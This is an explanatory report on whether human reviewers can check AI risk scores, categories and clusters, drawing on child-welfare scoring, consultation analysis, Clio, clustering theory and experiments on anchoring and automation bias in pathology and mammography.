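# Human review of AI scores, categories and clusters: can reviewers audit groupings they did not build?

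## What is a reviewer of model output asked to check?

Public agencies, hospitals and companies use machine-learning models to sort more cases than their staff could read closely. One model ranks reports of child neglect by risk, another puts letters to a ministry under subject headings, and a third gathers similar conversations into groups that nobody named in advance. Often a person reviews the result, and may change it, before anyone acts on it. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, report that many fields now regard such oversight as a critical and perhaps final safeguard, though what it should consist of is usually unsettled.

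The In-Mind article *Human oversight of AI* lists several possible purposes for oversight, including finding errors, making a process transparent and letting people contest a decision. It urges organisations to decide which purpose they mean. When a model sorts cases into groups, finding errors can mean checking whether a case belongs in its group or whether the groups themselves are sensible. In this report, a *grouping* is any score band, category or cluster that a model produces, and a *scheme* is the whole set of groupings, including their number, boundaries and names.

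### How scores, categories and clusters come about

A *score* is a number that a model gives a case, such as an estimated probability of some outcome. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) studies one in a Colorado county, where teams of about five social workers choose which reported families to investigate. The score estimates how likely the agency is to remove a child from home within two years. Its developers trained a logistic regression, a standard formula for estimating a probability from many weighted inputs, on roughly 500,000 records of reports from 2010 to 2014. Most of the model's predictive power comes from the household's earlier contact with child protection, and the new allegation is not an input.

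The developers then turned each probability into a band from 1 to 20. A child's predicted likelihood of removal is below 0.5% in band 1, 14% in band 15 and 48% in band 20, so it rises far more over the last five steps than over the first fourteen.

A *category* is a named group that someone has defined before the model assigns cases to it. The British government's tool Consult uses categories to analyse answers to public consultations. Software first proposes themes based on patterns in the answers. For a consultation on advertising unhealthy food, according to the official record, DSIT's *Consult*, these could include "freedom of choice" or "making healthy food cheaper". The policy team adds, edits or removes themes, which become categories when the team signs off the list. A language model then assigns one or more of them to every answer.

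An algorithm forms a *cluster* from similarities in the data, without a definition fixed beforehand, and the cluster is named last. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system at the AI company Anthropic that clusters conversations with its assistant, Claude. A language model summarises each conversation, and a second model converts the summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning near one another. An algorithm called k-means places a chosen number of centres among these points, then repeatedly assigns each conversation to its nearest centre and moves each centre to the middle of its conversations. Finally, a language model reads a sample of summaries from each cluster and writes a title.

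Two of the builders' choices shape the clusters. The first is the question that each summary answers. A conversation will have different neighbours if the summary describes its topic than if it describes the user's prompting style. The second is the number of clusters, which the team adjusts to the size of the dataset and which can run to many thousands. Tamkin and colleagues found that conversation types form a continuum, so a different number would have put the borders elsewhere, and no single set of borders is correct.

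### What is on the screen

Reviewers see little of this when they decide. In Colorado, the team heard the allegation read aloud, and then one member opened the tool. It displayed each child's band, with the household's highest band most prominent and the probability in a bottom corner. It gave no reason for the band. The workers seem to have discussed only the number from 1 to 20.

Consult's reviewers also saw only a small part of the data at a time. Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) describes a screen with one question, one person's written answer, and tickboxes showing the themes the model had attached. The 125 reviewers could change the ticks, save, and move on to the next answer. They spent a median of 19 seconds per answer.

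Gaube and colleagues call work on single outputs real-time oversight. They separate it from systemic oversight, in which someone studies results over days or weeks to retrain or redesign the system, and from compliance oversight, which enforces legal and contractual duties. In their hospital example, a radiologist corrects the AI's report on one patient, while a clinical safety officer watches for drift, a change in the model's performance over time. Some warning signs, such as a shift in the overall distribution of outputs, are visible only to someone who looks across many outputs, as the officer does.

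An outside auditor may get even more information. Black-box access lets an auditor query a system and observe its outputs. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue that auditors should also have access to the system's inner workings and to the data, code, documentation and internal test results behind it. A caseworker with one score for one family has less information than even a black-box auditor, who can submit a second, slightly altered file and see whether the score changes.

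### Three tasks

A reviewer checks an assignment by reading one case and deciding whether it belongs in the group the model chose, taking the groups themselves as given. A case placed in the wrong group is an *assignment error*.

A reviewer checks a group by reading many of its members together. The reviewer judges the group's *coherence*, the degree to which its members seem to share one describable feature, and whether its name describes that feature fairly. Anthropic's staff did both checks by hand on 183 of Clio's clusters and 5,904 assignments. On average, 3% of the conversations in a cluster did not clearly belong there. Titles were accurate for 99% of clusters from ordinary traffic and 96% of clusters from traffic that safety systems had flagged, where the usual fault was too generic a name. In a separate run on artificial conversations with known topics, many questions about geopolitics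 were placed in a cluster titled "explain complex topics and troubleshoot technology issues". The title is technically correct, as Tamkin and colleagues say, but the cluster can't be used to find out how often people ask about geopolitics.

To check the scheme, a reviewer asks whether the number of groups, their boundaries and their names suit the decision that someone will base on them. A *scheme error* is a fault in the groups themselves, such as an arbitrary boundary, a misleading name or a missing group.

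An invented example shows how different these tasks can be. A water company receives 1,000 complaints in a month, and a model sorts them into five groups: billing (420), leaks and repairs (260), low pressure (130), staff conduct (90) and other (100). Sixty of the complaints mention brown water. One customer writes that the water turned brown after a pipe repair, and the model puts that complaint and 21 similar ones in leaks and repairs. It puts 15 complaints about paying for undrinkable water in billing, nine about dismissive engineers in staff conduct, and the remaining 14 in other.

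A reviewer who opens these complaints one by one will correctly approve every assignment. Reading a whole group is of limited help, because 22 complaints about colour among 260 about leaks and repairs do not make the group look incoherent. The fault is that the scheme has no group for water quality, so the monthly report contains no sign of possible contamination. A random sample of 50 complaints would include about three of the sixty, probably under different headings. The same five groups may work well for sending each complaint to the right department, but they fail when the company uses the counts to look for hazards.

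Consult's designers split the work this way, with policy experts signing off the list of themes and reviewers then checking individual answers. Reviewers could also choose "None of the above" for answers outside the listed themes. They did so for 4.5% of the 70,738 answers in the main phase, which reassured the Incubator for AI that the list had missed no common theme. The figure is reasonable evidence about answers that fit no theme, but weak evidence about answers like the brown-water complaints, which fit a listed theme well enough that a reviewer has no reason to choose "None of the above". According to a Digital Government Hub summary, the areas for improvement after an earlier trial with the Scottish Government included theme sign-off and the detection of missing themes.

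### What someone who did not build the system lacks

The Colorado workers were better informed than most reviewers. They knew what kinds of information went into the score and what it predicted, and they could look up nearly all of that information themselves. They also had the new allegation, which the model did not use. But the training records stopped in 2014, almost six years before the study began in November 2020. The developers had published the full list of several hundred candidate features, but under an agreement with the county they did not disclose which ones the fitted model used. They chose this kind of model over others because it ran faster, but workers could not learn about the alternatives from the 1-to-20 score on their screens.

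Error rates are just as hard to see from one file. The Colorado model ranks a child whom the agency later removed above one whom it did not about 76 times in 100. A worker could discover that figure only by following many children for two years. A single file also leaves out the cases in other groups, which the water company's reviewer would have needed most.

Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) describes an extreme case. When the Dutch tax authority's system for spotting childcare benefits fraud flagged someone, a civil servant had to review that person by hand with no information about why the risk score was high.

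### Counting a reviewer's mistakes

For assignments, a reviewer can go wrong in two ways, and a two-by-two table separates them.

| | Model's output is right | Model's output is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer accepts it** | Correct acceptance | Missed error |
| **Reviewer rejects or changes it** | Needless change | Caught error |

*Undercorrection* is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer accepts, and *overcorrection* is the share of right outputs that the reviewer changes or rejects. These definitions come from *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), which showed people emissions tables from company reports together with a figure "according to the AI" and asked whether the figure was correct. Seven tables counted towards the result, and four of them had a wrong figure. A reviewer who accepted every figure would score 3 out of 7 for accuracy, with no overcorrection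 and 100% undercorrection. In ordinary work, where a model might be right 95 times in 100, the same reviewer would be 95% accurate without catching a single error, so accuracy alone is a poor measure of a reviewer. In practice, people miss some kinds of error much more often than others.

Filling in the table requires *reference labels*, labels that someone made separately from the output being tested. Beck and colleagues got theirs from experts. Britain's Department for Transport and the Alan Turing Institute tested a consultation tool against human analysis in a blind design, then in a live pilot where reviewers saw the tool's output first and amended it. Agreement in the live pilot is harder to interpret, because an output that reviewers left unchanged may be correct or may be an error they missed.

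Scores fit the table badly. If the agency never removes a particular child in band 20, that doesn't make the 48% estimate wrong. The estimate is wrong only if, among many such children, the share the agency removes is far from 48%. An *override*, a reviewer's decision that departs from the model's output, need not mean that the reviewer or the model made an error. For example, Colorado law requires an investigation when a child with no history is the subject of a clear allegation of sexual abuse, however low the score. The table also has no cell for a scheme error. The brown-water month contains no wrong outputs, so its accuracy is perfect and its undercorrection rate is undefined, because it would require dividing zero by zero.

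### Anchoring and automation bias

*Anchoring* occurs when a value seen first pulls a person's judgement towards it more than the value's reliability justifies. A social worker who raises an estimate after seeing a well-tested score may be learning from the score rather than anchoring on it. *Automation bias* means accepting a machine's output with too little checking, including when other evidence contradicts it. A reviewer who reads the whole file carefully can still anchor, whereas automation bias is a failure to look at the evidence or give it weight.

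The second term comes from aviation research of the 1990s. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes two forms of it. In an omission error, people miss a problem because the automated aid did not detect it. In a commission error, they follow the aid's instruction without verifying it, or despite indications that contradict it. Her group had 80 students fly simulated flights with 100 events that required a response. Only half of the students had an automated monitoring aid, and the experimenters told them that it could fail and that every other instrument was accurate.

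The aid gave no prompt on six events, and students who had it missed 2.44 of these on average, against 0.18 for students who had only the instruments. On six other events the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted, and students followed 3.92 of the six on average. Blind faith does not explain this well, because the students underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing about 81% when it was 94%. Over all 100 events, students with the aid still did better, with 88.67 correct responses on average against 83.68 for those without it. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied the same question in pilots of aircraft with electronic cockpit displays, and defined the bias as the use of automated cues in place of vigilant searching.

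A commission error corresponds to a missed error in the table. An omission error corresponds to a case that a model leaves in a low-risk band, where no one opens the file. The parallel is closest for assignments, because Skitka's students always had an accurate gauge to compare with the aid, much as a reviewer can compare a theme with the answer on the screen. For a fault in the scheme, the nearest equivalent to that gauge is the set of cases in other groups, which the screens in Colorado and in Consult did not show.

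## How could anyone know that a grouping is right?

Reviewers can check a category against reference labels, as Skitka's students could check against an accurate gauge. Once a policy team has defined "freedom of choice" as a theme, two people who have not seen the model's output can apply the definition to the same 500 answers, and the organisation can count how often the model's labels differ from theirs. If the two people often disagree, the definition is probably too vague. A score can be checked too, but it takes longer because someone has to wait for the outcomes.

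Reviewers can check a cluster only against the title it was given after it was formed. Comparing its conversations with that title will find a misplaced one, but it won't show whether topic was the right basis for the groups, because the title came from the grouping.

Ullmann, Hennig and Boulesteix (2021), in *Validation of cluster analysis results on validation data*, explain that a clustering is harder to validate than a prediction model because nobody knows the "true labels". Even when a dataset comes with labels, they add, other groupings of the same data may be equally legitimate and more useful. Developers can test an algorithm on artificial data in which they planted the groups, but a good result there does not show that the real data contain groups of that kind.

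### What k-means minimises

The k-means algorithm, which Clio uses, has a precise standard of success. MIT's *Clustering* (2024), a chapter of course notes, separates that standard from the steps that pursue it. For a chosen number of clusters, k, the best clustering is the one with the smallest total squared error:

E = Σⱼ Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − μⱼ‖²

Here xᵢ is the list of measurements for case i, μⱼ is the mean of the cases in cluster j, and k is the number of clusters. E is the sum of the squared distances from every case to the mean of its own cluster. The algorithm starts with centres that are usually random, then alternates between assigning each case to its nearest centre and moving each centre to the mean of its cases. Neither step can increase E, so the process always settles. Depending on where the centres started, it may settle on a grouping with a higher E than one it never reached, so analysts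 often run it several times and keep the result with the lowest E.

People can't choose the number of clusters, k, by minimizing the error E. The lowest achievable E never rises as k grows, and it reaches zero when every case has its own cluster, a grouping from which they learn nothing about the data.

### Four complaints, two answers

Suppose the water company wants to group four customers into two clusters using two measures. Each customer has made 0 or 2 earlier complaints and has waited 0 or 3 weeks for a reply. The four customers are the points (0,0), (0,3), (2,0) and (2,3).

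Grouping the customers by waiting time puts (0,0) with (2,0), and (0,3) with (2,3). The cluster means are (1,0) and (1,3). Every customer is 1 from their cluster's mean, so E is 4 × 1² = 4. Grouping by earlier complaints gives means of (0,1.5) and (2,1.5). Every customer is now 1.5 from their cluster's mean, so E is 4 × 1.5² = 9. Grouping by waiting time is better by this measure because its E is lower.

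Suppose someone records the wait in fortnights instead of weeks, so 3 weeks becomes 1.5 fortnights. Grouping by waiting time still has an error of 4. Grouping by earlier complaints now puts each customer 0.75 from the mean, and its error falls to 4 × 0.75² = 2.25.

| Squared error | Wait in weeks | Wait in fortnights |
|---|---|---|
| **Group by waiting time** | 4 | 4 |
| **Group by earlier complaints** | 9 | 2.25 |

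A different grouping now has the lower error, although the customers are the same. The same four points also show why the starting centres matter. If the wait is measured in weeks and k-means starts from (0,1.5) and (2,1.5), each customer is already nearest to the centre of their own group in the worse grouping, so the algorithm stops there with an error of 9.

A common remedy is to rescale the measures to a similar range, as MIT's notes suggest for data stretched out along one measure. Here the two groupings then tie, because they have the same error once both measures vary equally. Rescaling amounts to deciding that differences in waiting time and in earlier complaints matter equally. A manager looking for slow departments would give waiting time more weight, while one looking for recurring problems would give more weight to earlier complaints.

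The choice is harder to see with text. An embedding has no units to convert, such as weeks to fortnights, but the embedding model affects which conversations count as close.

### Kleinberg's theorem

A cleverer algorithm would not remove the need for such choices. Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, considered every method that takes the distances between all pairs of cases and returns a single set of groups, with each case in exactly one. He proposed three conditions that look reasonable for any such method:

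- *Scale invariance*: multiplying every distance by the same positive number leaves the groups unchanged.
- *Richness*: for every possible way of dividing the cases, some set of distances leads the method to return it.
- *Consistency*: if cases in the same group move closer together, or stay put, and cases in different groups move further apart, or stay put, the groups remain the same.

Kleinberg proved that no method satisfies all three. Richness means that some set of distances, A, makes the method put every case in its own group, and another set, B, makes it put all the cases together. Now suppose every distance in B is multiplied by a number large enough that each one exceeds the corresponding distance in A. Scale invariance requires the method to keep all the cases together. But every case in A is its own group, so all the distances in A are between groups. The enlarged B is therefore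 A with its between-group distances increased, and consistency requires the method to keep every case separate, which contradicts scale invariance.

Scale invariance concerns multiplying all the distances by the same factor. Switching from weeks to fortnights shrinks one measure and leaves the other unchanged, so the example of the four complaints does not violate the condition. K-means with a fixed k satisfies it, because doubling every distance multiplies every candidate grouping's error by four, so their ranking stays the same. K-means fails richness because it always returns k groups.

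Most of the argument since 2002 has been about consistency. In *Hierarchical Clustering Can Jointly Satisfy Richness, Consistency, and Scale Invariance*, Kuroda, Dreveton and colleagues (2026) explain why this requirement is odd. If the members of one cluster move closer together unevenly, they can form two tight groups with a gap between them. Because no distance within the original cluster has grown, consistency requires the method to keep it as a single cluster and ignore the two obvious new ones.

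Relaxing the condition in any of several ways removes the contradiction. Ackerman and Ben-David, in *Measures of Clustering Quality*, reject the view that the theorem makes clustering impossible to define. They apply the conditions to a measure that grades a clustering instead of to the method that produces it. Consistency then means that tightening the groups and moving them further apart must not lower the clustering's grade, though another clustering's grade may rise more and end up higher.

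*Clustering Redemption* (Cohen-Addad, Kanade and Mallmann-Trenn, 2018) requires the groups to stay the same only if the best number of groups has not changed. It defines the best number as the one at which adding the last group reduces the error by the largest factor. The k-means objective satisfies the paper's conditions when the clusters are well separated and roughly equal in size, but it violates Kleinberg's version of consistency even on very well separated data.

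Kuroda and colleagues change the output to nested groups, so the original cluster can stay in the result with the two knots inside it. A method can then satisfy versions of all three conditions at once. However, infinitely many methods do, and many of them are incompatible with one another. The clusters they all share are those sufficiently far from everything else. This is somewhat reassuring for data with wide gaps, but much less so for conversations that form a continuum, as Clio's do.

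So the theorem is weaker than its title suggests, but none of these replies gives a way to identify a single correct clustering of a given dataset. *Clustering* (von Luxburg, Williamson and Guyon, 2012) argues that this is the wrong goal, because nobody can evaluate a clustering without knowing what the user wants it for, and different uses need different tests. In an example from *CIPHE* (Eklund, Forsman and Drewes, 2024), whether news articles about sport form one topic or three (basketball, football and tennis) depends on the application.

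Some clusterings are still better than others for a given purpose. If the water company wants to find slow departments, grouping by earlier complaints is a mistake, and anyone who knows the purpose can explain why. A reviewer who doesn't know the purpose has no basis for calling either grouping right.

### What a band hides

Outcomes can show that a probability score is too high or too low. But when an organisation divides the scores into bands, it creates a grouping, and outcomes do not determine where the cut-offs should go.

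Suppose a model gives four scores equally often, 0.05, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.95, and each one is accurate. A cut at 0.5 puts the first two in a low band and the last two in a high band. On average, 27% of the cases in the low band have the outcome, against 73% in the high band. A reviewer who sees only the bands and these averages will believe that the outcome is 46 percentage points more likely for a case at 0.51 than for one at 0.49, when the difference is two points. The reviewer will also treat cases at 0.51 and 0.95 alike, although the outcome is nearly twice as likely at 0.95.

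More bands reduce the loss but don't remove it. They can also mislead if the steps between them are unequal, as they are in Colorado. A worker who sees only the band could easily assume that a move from 8 to 10 is as serious as a move from 18 to 20.

An agency can have good reason to set a cutoff, such as having only enough staff for 200 investigations a month. Whether that cutoff is justified depends on staffing and on how much harm each kind of mistake does, and reference labels can't confirm it. Needing a cutoff is also no reason to hide the score from the reviewer.

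Research on diabetes gives some idea of how much information a group label can lose. In *Disease progression and treatment response in data-driven subgroups of type 2 diabetes*, Dennis, Shields and colleagues (2019) used data from 4,351 patients in a clinical trial to reproduce five clusters that earlier researchers had proposed as types of diabetes. They then compared how well the clusters and ordinary clinical measurements predicted what happened to the patients.

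The review *Type 2 Diabetes* reports that the clusters differed in how fast blood sugar control worsened, in kidney disease and in response to drugs. But age at diagnosis alone explained the worsening of blood sugar control about as well as the clusters did. A measure of kidney function at the start predicted the time to chronic kidney disease better than the clusters, and a model using sex, age, body mass index and an initial blood sugar measure predicted response to treatment better. This evidence is about clusters, so it applies to score bands only by analogy. In both, a label replaces measurements that varied within the group.

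### Checks that remain

An analyst with the whole dataset can still learn a lot about a clustering. A quick way is to calculate an index of how compact and well separated the clusters are. Wycik, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Cluster Analysis with Resampling for Validation and Exploration (CARVE)*, warn that the popular indices assume compact, roughly round clusters, which real data often lack. Their software uses resampling, which makes no assumption about cluster shape.

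To measure stability, the software draws two random subsamples of the data and clusters each one separately. It then measures how closely the two clusterings agree on the cases that appear in both subsamples, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement). It repeats this many times and averages the results. It also records how often each pair of cases was placed in the same cluster when both were in the subsample. An analyst can use these figures to see which clusters are stable and which individual cases move between clusters.

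A clustering that changes greatly under this test deserves little trust. A stable clustering may still be useless, however. Wycik and colleagues call stability necessary but not sufficient, because very simple clusterings are often stable without being informative. The water company's customers show another limit. With 100 customers at each of the four points, resampling would repeatedly group them by waiting time if the wait is measured in weeks, and by earlier complaints if it is measured in fortnights. Each grouping would look almost perfectly stable. To expose the disagreement, the analyst has to vary the scaling as well as the sample, which the software allows.

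New data test a clustering more strictly than subsamples of the original data do. Ullmann and colleagues recommend setting aside part of the data, usually half, before anyone chooses an algorithm or a number of clusters. The analyst later assigns the reserved cases to the original clusters, runs the same algorithm on them separately, and compares the two results. If the reserved half has already influenced the choice of method, the comparison will overstate how well the clusters replicate.

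The diabetes clusters have been tested this way in other populations. *Replication and cross-validation of type 2 diabetes subtypes based on clinical variables* describes a new clustering of 15,940 people in three separate cohorts, with two of the original measures replaced by ones that clinics can obtain more easily. Three of the original clusters reappeared clearly. A fourth, mild age-related diabetes, corresponded to two groups, one of which was marked by high HDL cholesterol. HDL cholesterol was one of the replacement measures, so the extra group probably resulted from the choice of inputs.

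**Prediction of an outside outcome.** If an algorithm clusters cancer patients by gene activity alone and the clusters differ in survival, they carry information about something the algorithm never received. The outcome has to stay out of the clustering, because groups formed partly from survival times would differ in survival automatically. The outcome also has to suit the purpose of the grouping. Clusters of complaints that predict which customers will leave the company may not help find contaminated water.

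**Comparison with rival schemes.** The diabetes clusters passed the outcome test, and their weakness appeared only when Dennis and colleagues compared them with simple measurements. It is also useful to compare a clustering with other clusterings. Wycik and colleagues analysed gene activity in 1,358 mouse stem cells sampled on four days as they developed. Three standard indices gave two as the best number of clusters, which merged stages of development. A resampling test gave four. In that test, a classifier learns the clusters from one part of the data and then predicts the clusters that the algorithm forms in the rest. The four clusters matched the four sampling days, which the algorithm had not used to form them.

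In a second dataset, experts had sorted bone marrow cells by hand into 14 types. The standard indices gave either seven or 15 as the best number of clusters, and resampling gave ten. The ten clusters matched the experts' types better than the alternatives did, with an agreement of 0.78 or 0.84, depending on the algorithm, compared with at most 0.63. Both comparisons relied on information from outside the clustering, namely the sampling days and the experts' sorting. A team that clusters complaints or conversations usually has neither, so it has to judge competing clusterings by how well each helps with the decision it needs to make.

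### With one case in hand

A reviewer who has a single file can perform only the first check in this table.

| Check | What it requires | Possible with one case? |
|---|---|---|
| **Does the case fit its category?** | The case and the written definition | Yes |
| **Is the score accurate?** | Outcomes for many cases with similar scores | No |
| **Is the clustering stable?** | The whole dataset and the means to cluster it again | No |
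| **Do the groups predict an outside outcome?** | Outcomes for many members of every group | No |
| **Would another scheme serve better?** | The dataset, at least one rival scheme and a stated purpose | No |

More skill or more time with the file would not change the last four answers. But the organisation can run the checks itself and show reviewers some of the results on screen. With the exact score, a reviewer could see that a case in the high band scored 0.51. For a cluster, the nearest equivalent is how often the case stayed with the same neighbours when an analyst repeated the clustering, or how much closer it is to its own cluster's centre than to the next nearest centre. Reviewers can use these figures to identify borderline cases, where a second opinion is most likely to be worth the effort.

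They would not have helped with the brown water, because a complaint about discoloured water after a pipe repair may be grouped firmly with other repair complaints and have a reassuring figure beside it.

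## Does seeing the model's output improve a judgement or pull it?

Anchoring on a model's answer and learning from it can look the same to an observer, because both move the reviewer's judgement toward that answer. Telling them apart requires working out how far the judgement should have moved. That depends on how often the reviewer and the model are each right, and on whether they tend to be wrong on the same cases.

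### When a reviewer should give way

Suppose 1,000 of the water company's complaints are half about billing and half about repairs. A reviewer working alone sorts 70% of them correctly, and the model sorts 85% correctly. Their errors are independent, so the model is no more likely to fail on the complaints the reviewer gets wrong than on the others.

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer right** | 595 | 105 |
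| **Reviewer wrong** | 255 | 45 |

The reviewer and the model disagree on 360 of the 1,000 complaints, and the model is right about 255 of those, or 71%. A reviewer who knows nothing more about these complaints does best by taking the model's answer every time. Doing so raises accuracy from 70% to 85% and agreement with the model from 64% to 100%, but it also replaces 105 correct judgements with wrong ones. Someone who saw only the agreement rate, or only the 105 reversals, might wrongly conclude that the reviewer was anchored by the model's answers. The 71% figure assumes that the reviewer and the model make errors independently. If they tend to fail on the same complaints, the model is right in an even larger share of their disagreements.

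This sensible reviewer is useless as a check, however. Undercorrection is 100%, and the company would get the same result without any review.

To do better than the model, the reviewer has to know which of their own judgements to keep. Suppose the reviewer is 90% accurate on half of the complaints and can only guess on the other half, with 50% accuracy, for an average of 70%. If they can tell which half a complaint is in, they can keep their own answers in the first half and use the model's answers, which are 85% accurate, in the second. The combined answers would be 87.5% accurate, more than either the reviewer's or the model's would be alone.

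### A disputed measure of anchoring

Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, put anchoring into a formula. When the two possible answers are equally likely beforehand, it reduces to:

odds of an answer = (odds from the file)^α × (odds from the model's output)^β

An unbiased reviewer has α = β = 1, and an anchored reviewer has a β above 1. For the complaints, the odds are 70 to 30 (2.3 to 1) for the reviewer's own reading and 85 to 15 (5.7 to 1) for the model's output, so an unbiased reviewer accepts the model's answer. With β = 2, the model's odds are squared to 32 to 1, and the reviewer would give up even a judgement that deserved 95% confidence (19 to 1).

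Nobody can observe β directly, so Rastogi and colleagues measured how often people agreed with the AI. In the first experiment, 47 online workers predicted whether students would pass a class. The team told them the AI was 85% accurate and chose 15 training examples that matched that figure, but on the test data the AI was right only 66.5% of the time. The team also reversed eight correct predictions among the 36 test questions, so the predictions workers saw were 58.3% accurate. Workers rejected 48% of the reversed predictions when they had 10 seconds per question and 67% when they had 25 seconds. The team concluded that more time reduces anchoring.

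A second experiment, with 479 workers, included a group that saw no AI predictions. That group was right 61.9% of the time and the AI 60%, while the four groups that saw the AI's predictions scored between 61% and 61.9%. Although the averages were similar, seeing the predictions helped on some questions and hurt on others. On questions that the AI got wrong with low confidence, workers who saw no predictions were right 61.8% of the time, compared with 36.2% to 43.8% for workers who saw the AI's answer.

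Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, objects to the label. The workers were told that the AI was 85% accurate, and their training confirmed it, so following its advice was reasonable given what they knew. To avoid losing any accuracy when the AI was wrong, they would have had to ignore it completely, and so lose the benefit when it was right. On questions the AI got right, the groups with AI did markedly better than the group without. Collins also doubts that disagreement measures adjustment from an anchor, because people may defer to the AI unless they see a clear reason not to.

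The formula supports him. A worker who believed the 85% figure and weighed it correctly would behave exactly like one who knew the true figure of 60% and had a β of about 4.3, so agreement rates can't distinguish the two. The classic anchoring experiment, which Collins also describes, does not have this problem. Tversky and Kahneman spun a rigged wheel in front of people and then asked what share of African countries belonged to the United Nations. People who saw the wheel stop at 10 estimated 25%, and people who saw it stop at 65 estimated 45%. Any pull was an error because the wheel carried no information about the question, whereas a model's output nearly always carries some.

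Still, the workers' losses were real whatever their cause, and they could occur without deception. Rastogi and colleagues note that a model's accuracy can fall when new cases differ from those used to test it. An agency that quotes old test results to its reviewers would then give them the same false belief. The remedy would be an up-to-date accuracy figure, ideally one for each kind of case. One group in the second experiment had extra time on low-confidence predictions and saw the word "low" or "high" beside each prediction. This group achieved the 43.8% on the AI's low-confidence errors, while the other three groups with AI stayed below 38%. The design can't separate the effect of the label from the effect of the extra time, but a group with the same extra time and no label reached only 37.5%.

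Collins thinks people more often give a model too little weight than too much. He reanalysed a 2018 forecasting experiment by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey in which some people could change a model's forecasts. On average, one group's changes made the forecasts neither better nor worse, and another group's made them worse.

### Pathologists with ten seconds to decide

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 participants, 25 of them pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in images of tissue. More than half had over 15 years' experience. Pathologists make this estimate at work, and it matters because a genetic test can give a false negative if the sample has too few tumour cells. For direct DNA sequencing, the threshold is 25%.

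Each participant estimated a percentage for each of 20 images without AI. Two weeks later, they repeated the task with an AI that displayed its own percentage and marked the cells it had detected. In both rounds, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. The AI was a working cell detector that was highly accurate on about half the images and substantially wrong on the rest. The reference labels were annotations verified by at least one expert pathologist.

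| Average distance from the reference, in percentage points | No countdown | Ten-second countdown |
|---|---|---|
| **Alone** | 13.55 | 15.29 |
| **With AI** | 11.74 | 12.23 |

Estimates improved with the AI. The countdown also seemed to do less damage when the AI was present, although that difference could be due to chance.

The results look worse at the 25% threshold. In 67 of the 560 judgements made with the AI, a participant switched to the AI's side of the threshold. Of these switches, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 overturned a correct judgement. Rosbach and colleagues report the 38 as an automation bias rate of 7%, which is their share of all 560 judgements. That total includes judgements where the AI was on the right side, so the rate among wrong outputs must be higher. Participants overturned 19 correct judgements with the countdown and 19 without it, but their final estimates in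 those cases were on average 27.8 points from the reference with the countdown and 19.4 without it.

An estimate can move closer to the truth and still fall on the wrong side of the cut-off between two bands, as when someone moves from 45% to 24% on a sample that is really 26%. An organisation that uses a score only to sort cases into bands should therefore also test whether its reviewers choose the right band.

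To measure anchoring, the team used the *weight of advice*, the share of the distance from a first estimate to the advice that a person travels:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Someone who starts at 40%, sees the AI's 60% and settles on 50% has given the AI's estimate a weight of 0.5. In a regression across all the images, the AI's estimate had a weight of 0.44 and the participant's own first estimate had a weight of 0.55. The AI's weight was 0.41 without the countdown and 0.48 with it. More experienced participants relied on the AI less.

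Rosbach and colleagues describe this as a moderate anchoring effect, but a weight of 0.44 is anchoring only if the AI's accuracy justified a lower one. For two independent and unbiased estimates, the most accurate average weights each in inverse proportion to its typical squared error. The AI's weight should therefore be 0.5 if it is as accurate as the pathologist, and 0.8 if its typical error is half as large as the pathologist's. Rosbach and colleagues also cite research that treats about 50% as a rational weight for independent, well-meant advice.

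Participants gave the AI's estimate a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the reference than their own first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. They could apparently tell good advice from bad to some extent, but they still moved towards the bad advice. The 0.30 does not prove a bias, because nobody could have given all the bad advice a weight of zero without knowing the reference label.

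The experiment had no group that made both sets of estimates without the AI, which makes most of its results harder to interpret. A pathologist who estimates the same image twice will sometimes cross the 25% line without any AI, so some of the 38 reversals may be ordinary inconsistency. Practice may explain part of the improvement, because the round with the AI always came second. The measured weight of the AI's estimates is probably also too high, because the AI and the pathologists were assessing the same tissue. Their final estimates would partly resemble the AI's even if they had all ignored it.

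### Suggested categories on mammograms

When the output is a category, the reviewer can't choose a value between their own judgement and the model's. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard set of categories for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI. The suggestions were right for the first 10 mammograms and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

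| Share of mammograms rated correctly | Right suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| **Inexperienced radiologists** | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| **Moderately experienced** | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| **Very experienced** | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped only when the AI's suggestion was wrong, and even then the very experienced group misjudged more than half of those cases. Sensible use of advice would produce some of this pattern, since people with better judgement have less reason to defer to it. The first 10 mammograms had also given the radiologists reason to trust the AI's suggestions.

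All 50 mammograms came with a suggestion, so the experiment can't show how the same radiologists would have done without one. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI and clinical reasoning, calls the study the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias, but warns against applying its figures directly to practice because the AI was simulated.

A study published in July 2026, led by Yan Chen of the University of Nottingham, compared mammogram reading with and without a commercial AI tool. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, 10 readers interpreted 60 cases alone and again with the tool six weeks later. On the 14 cancers that the tool missed, the median share of cancers that readers detected (their sensitivity) fell from 71% unaided to 39% with it. Eye-tracking cameras recorded slightly fewer and shorter fixations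 on these cases, which fits automation bias. The readers had a median of 14 years' experience, according to *Automation bias in action* by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, which appears to be an abstract of the same study.

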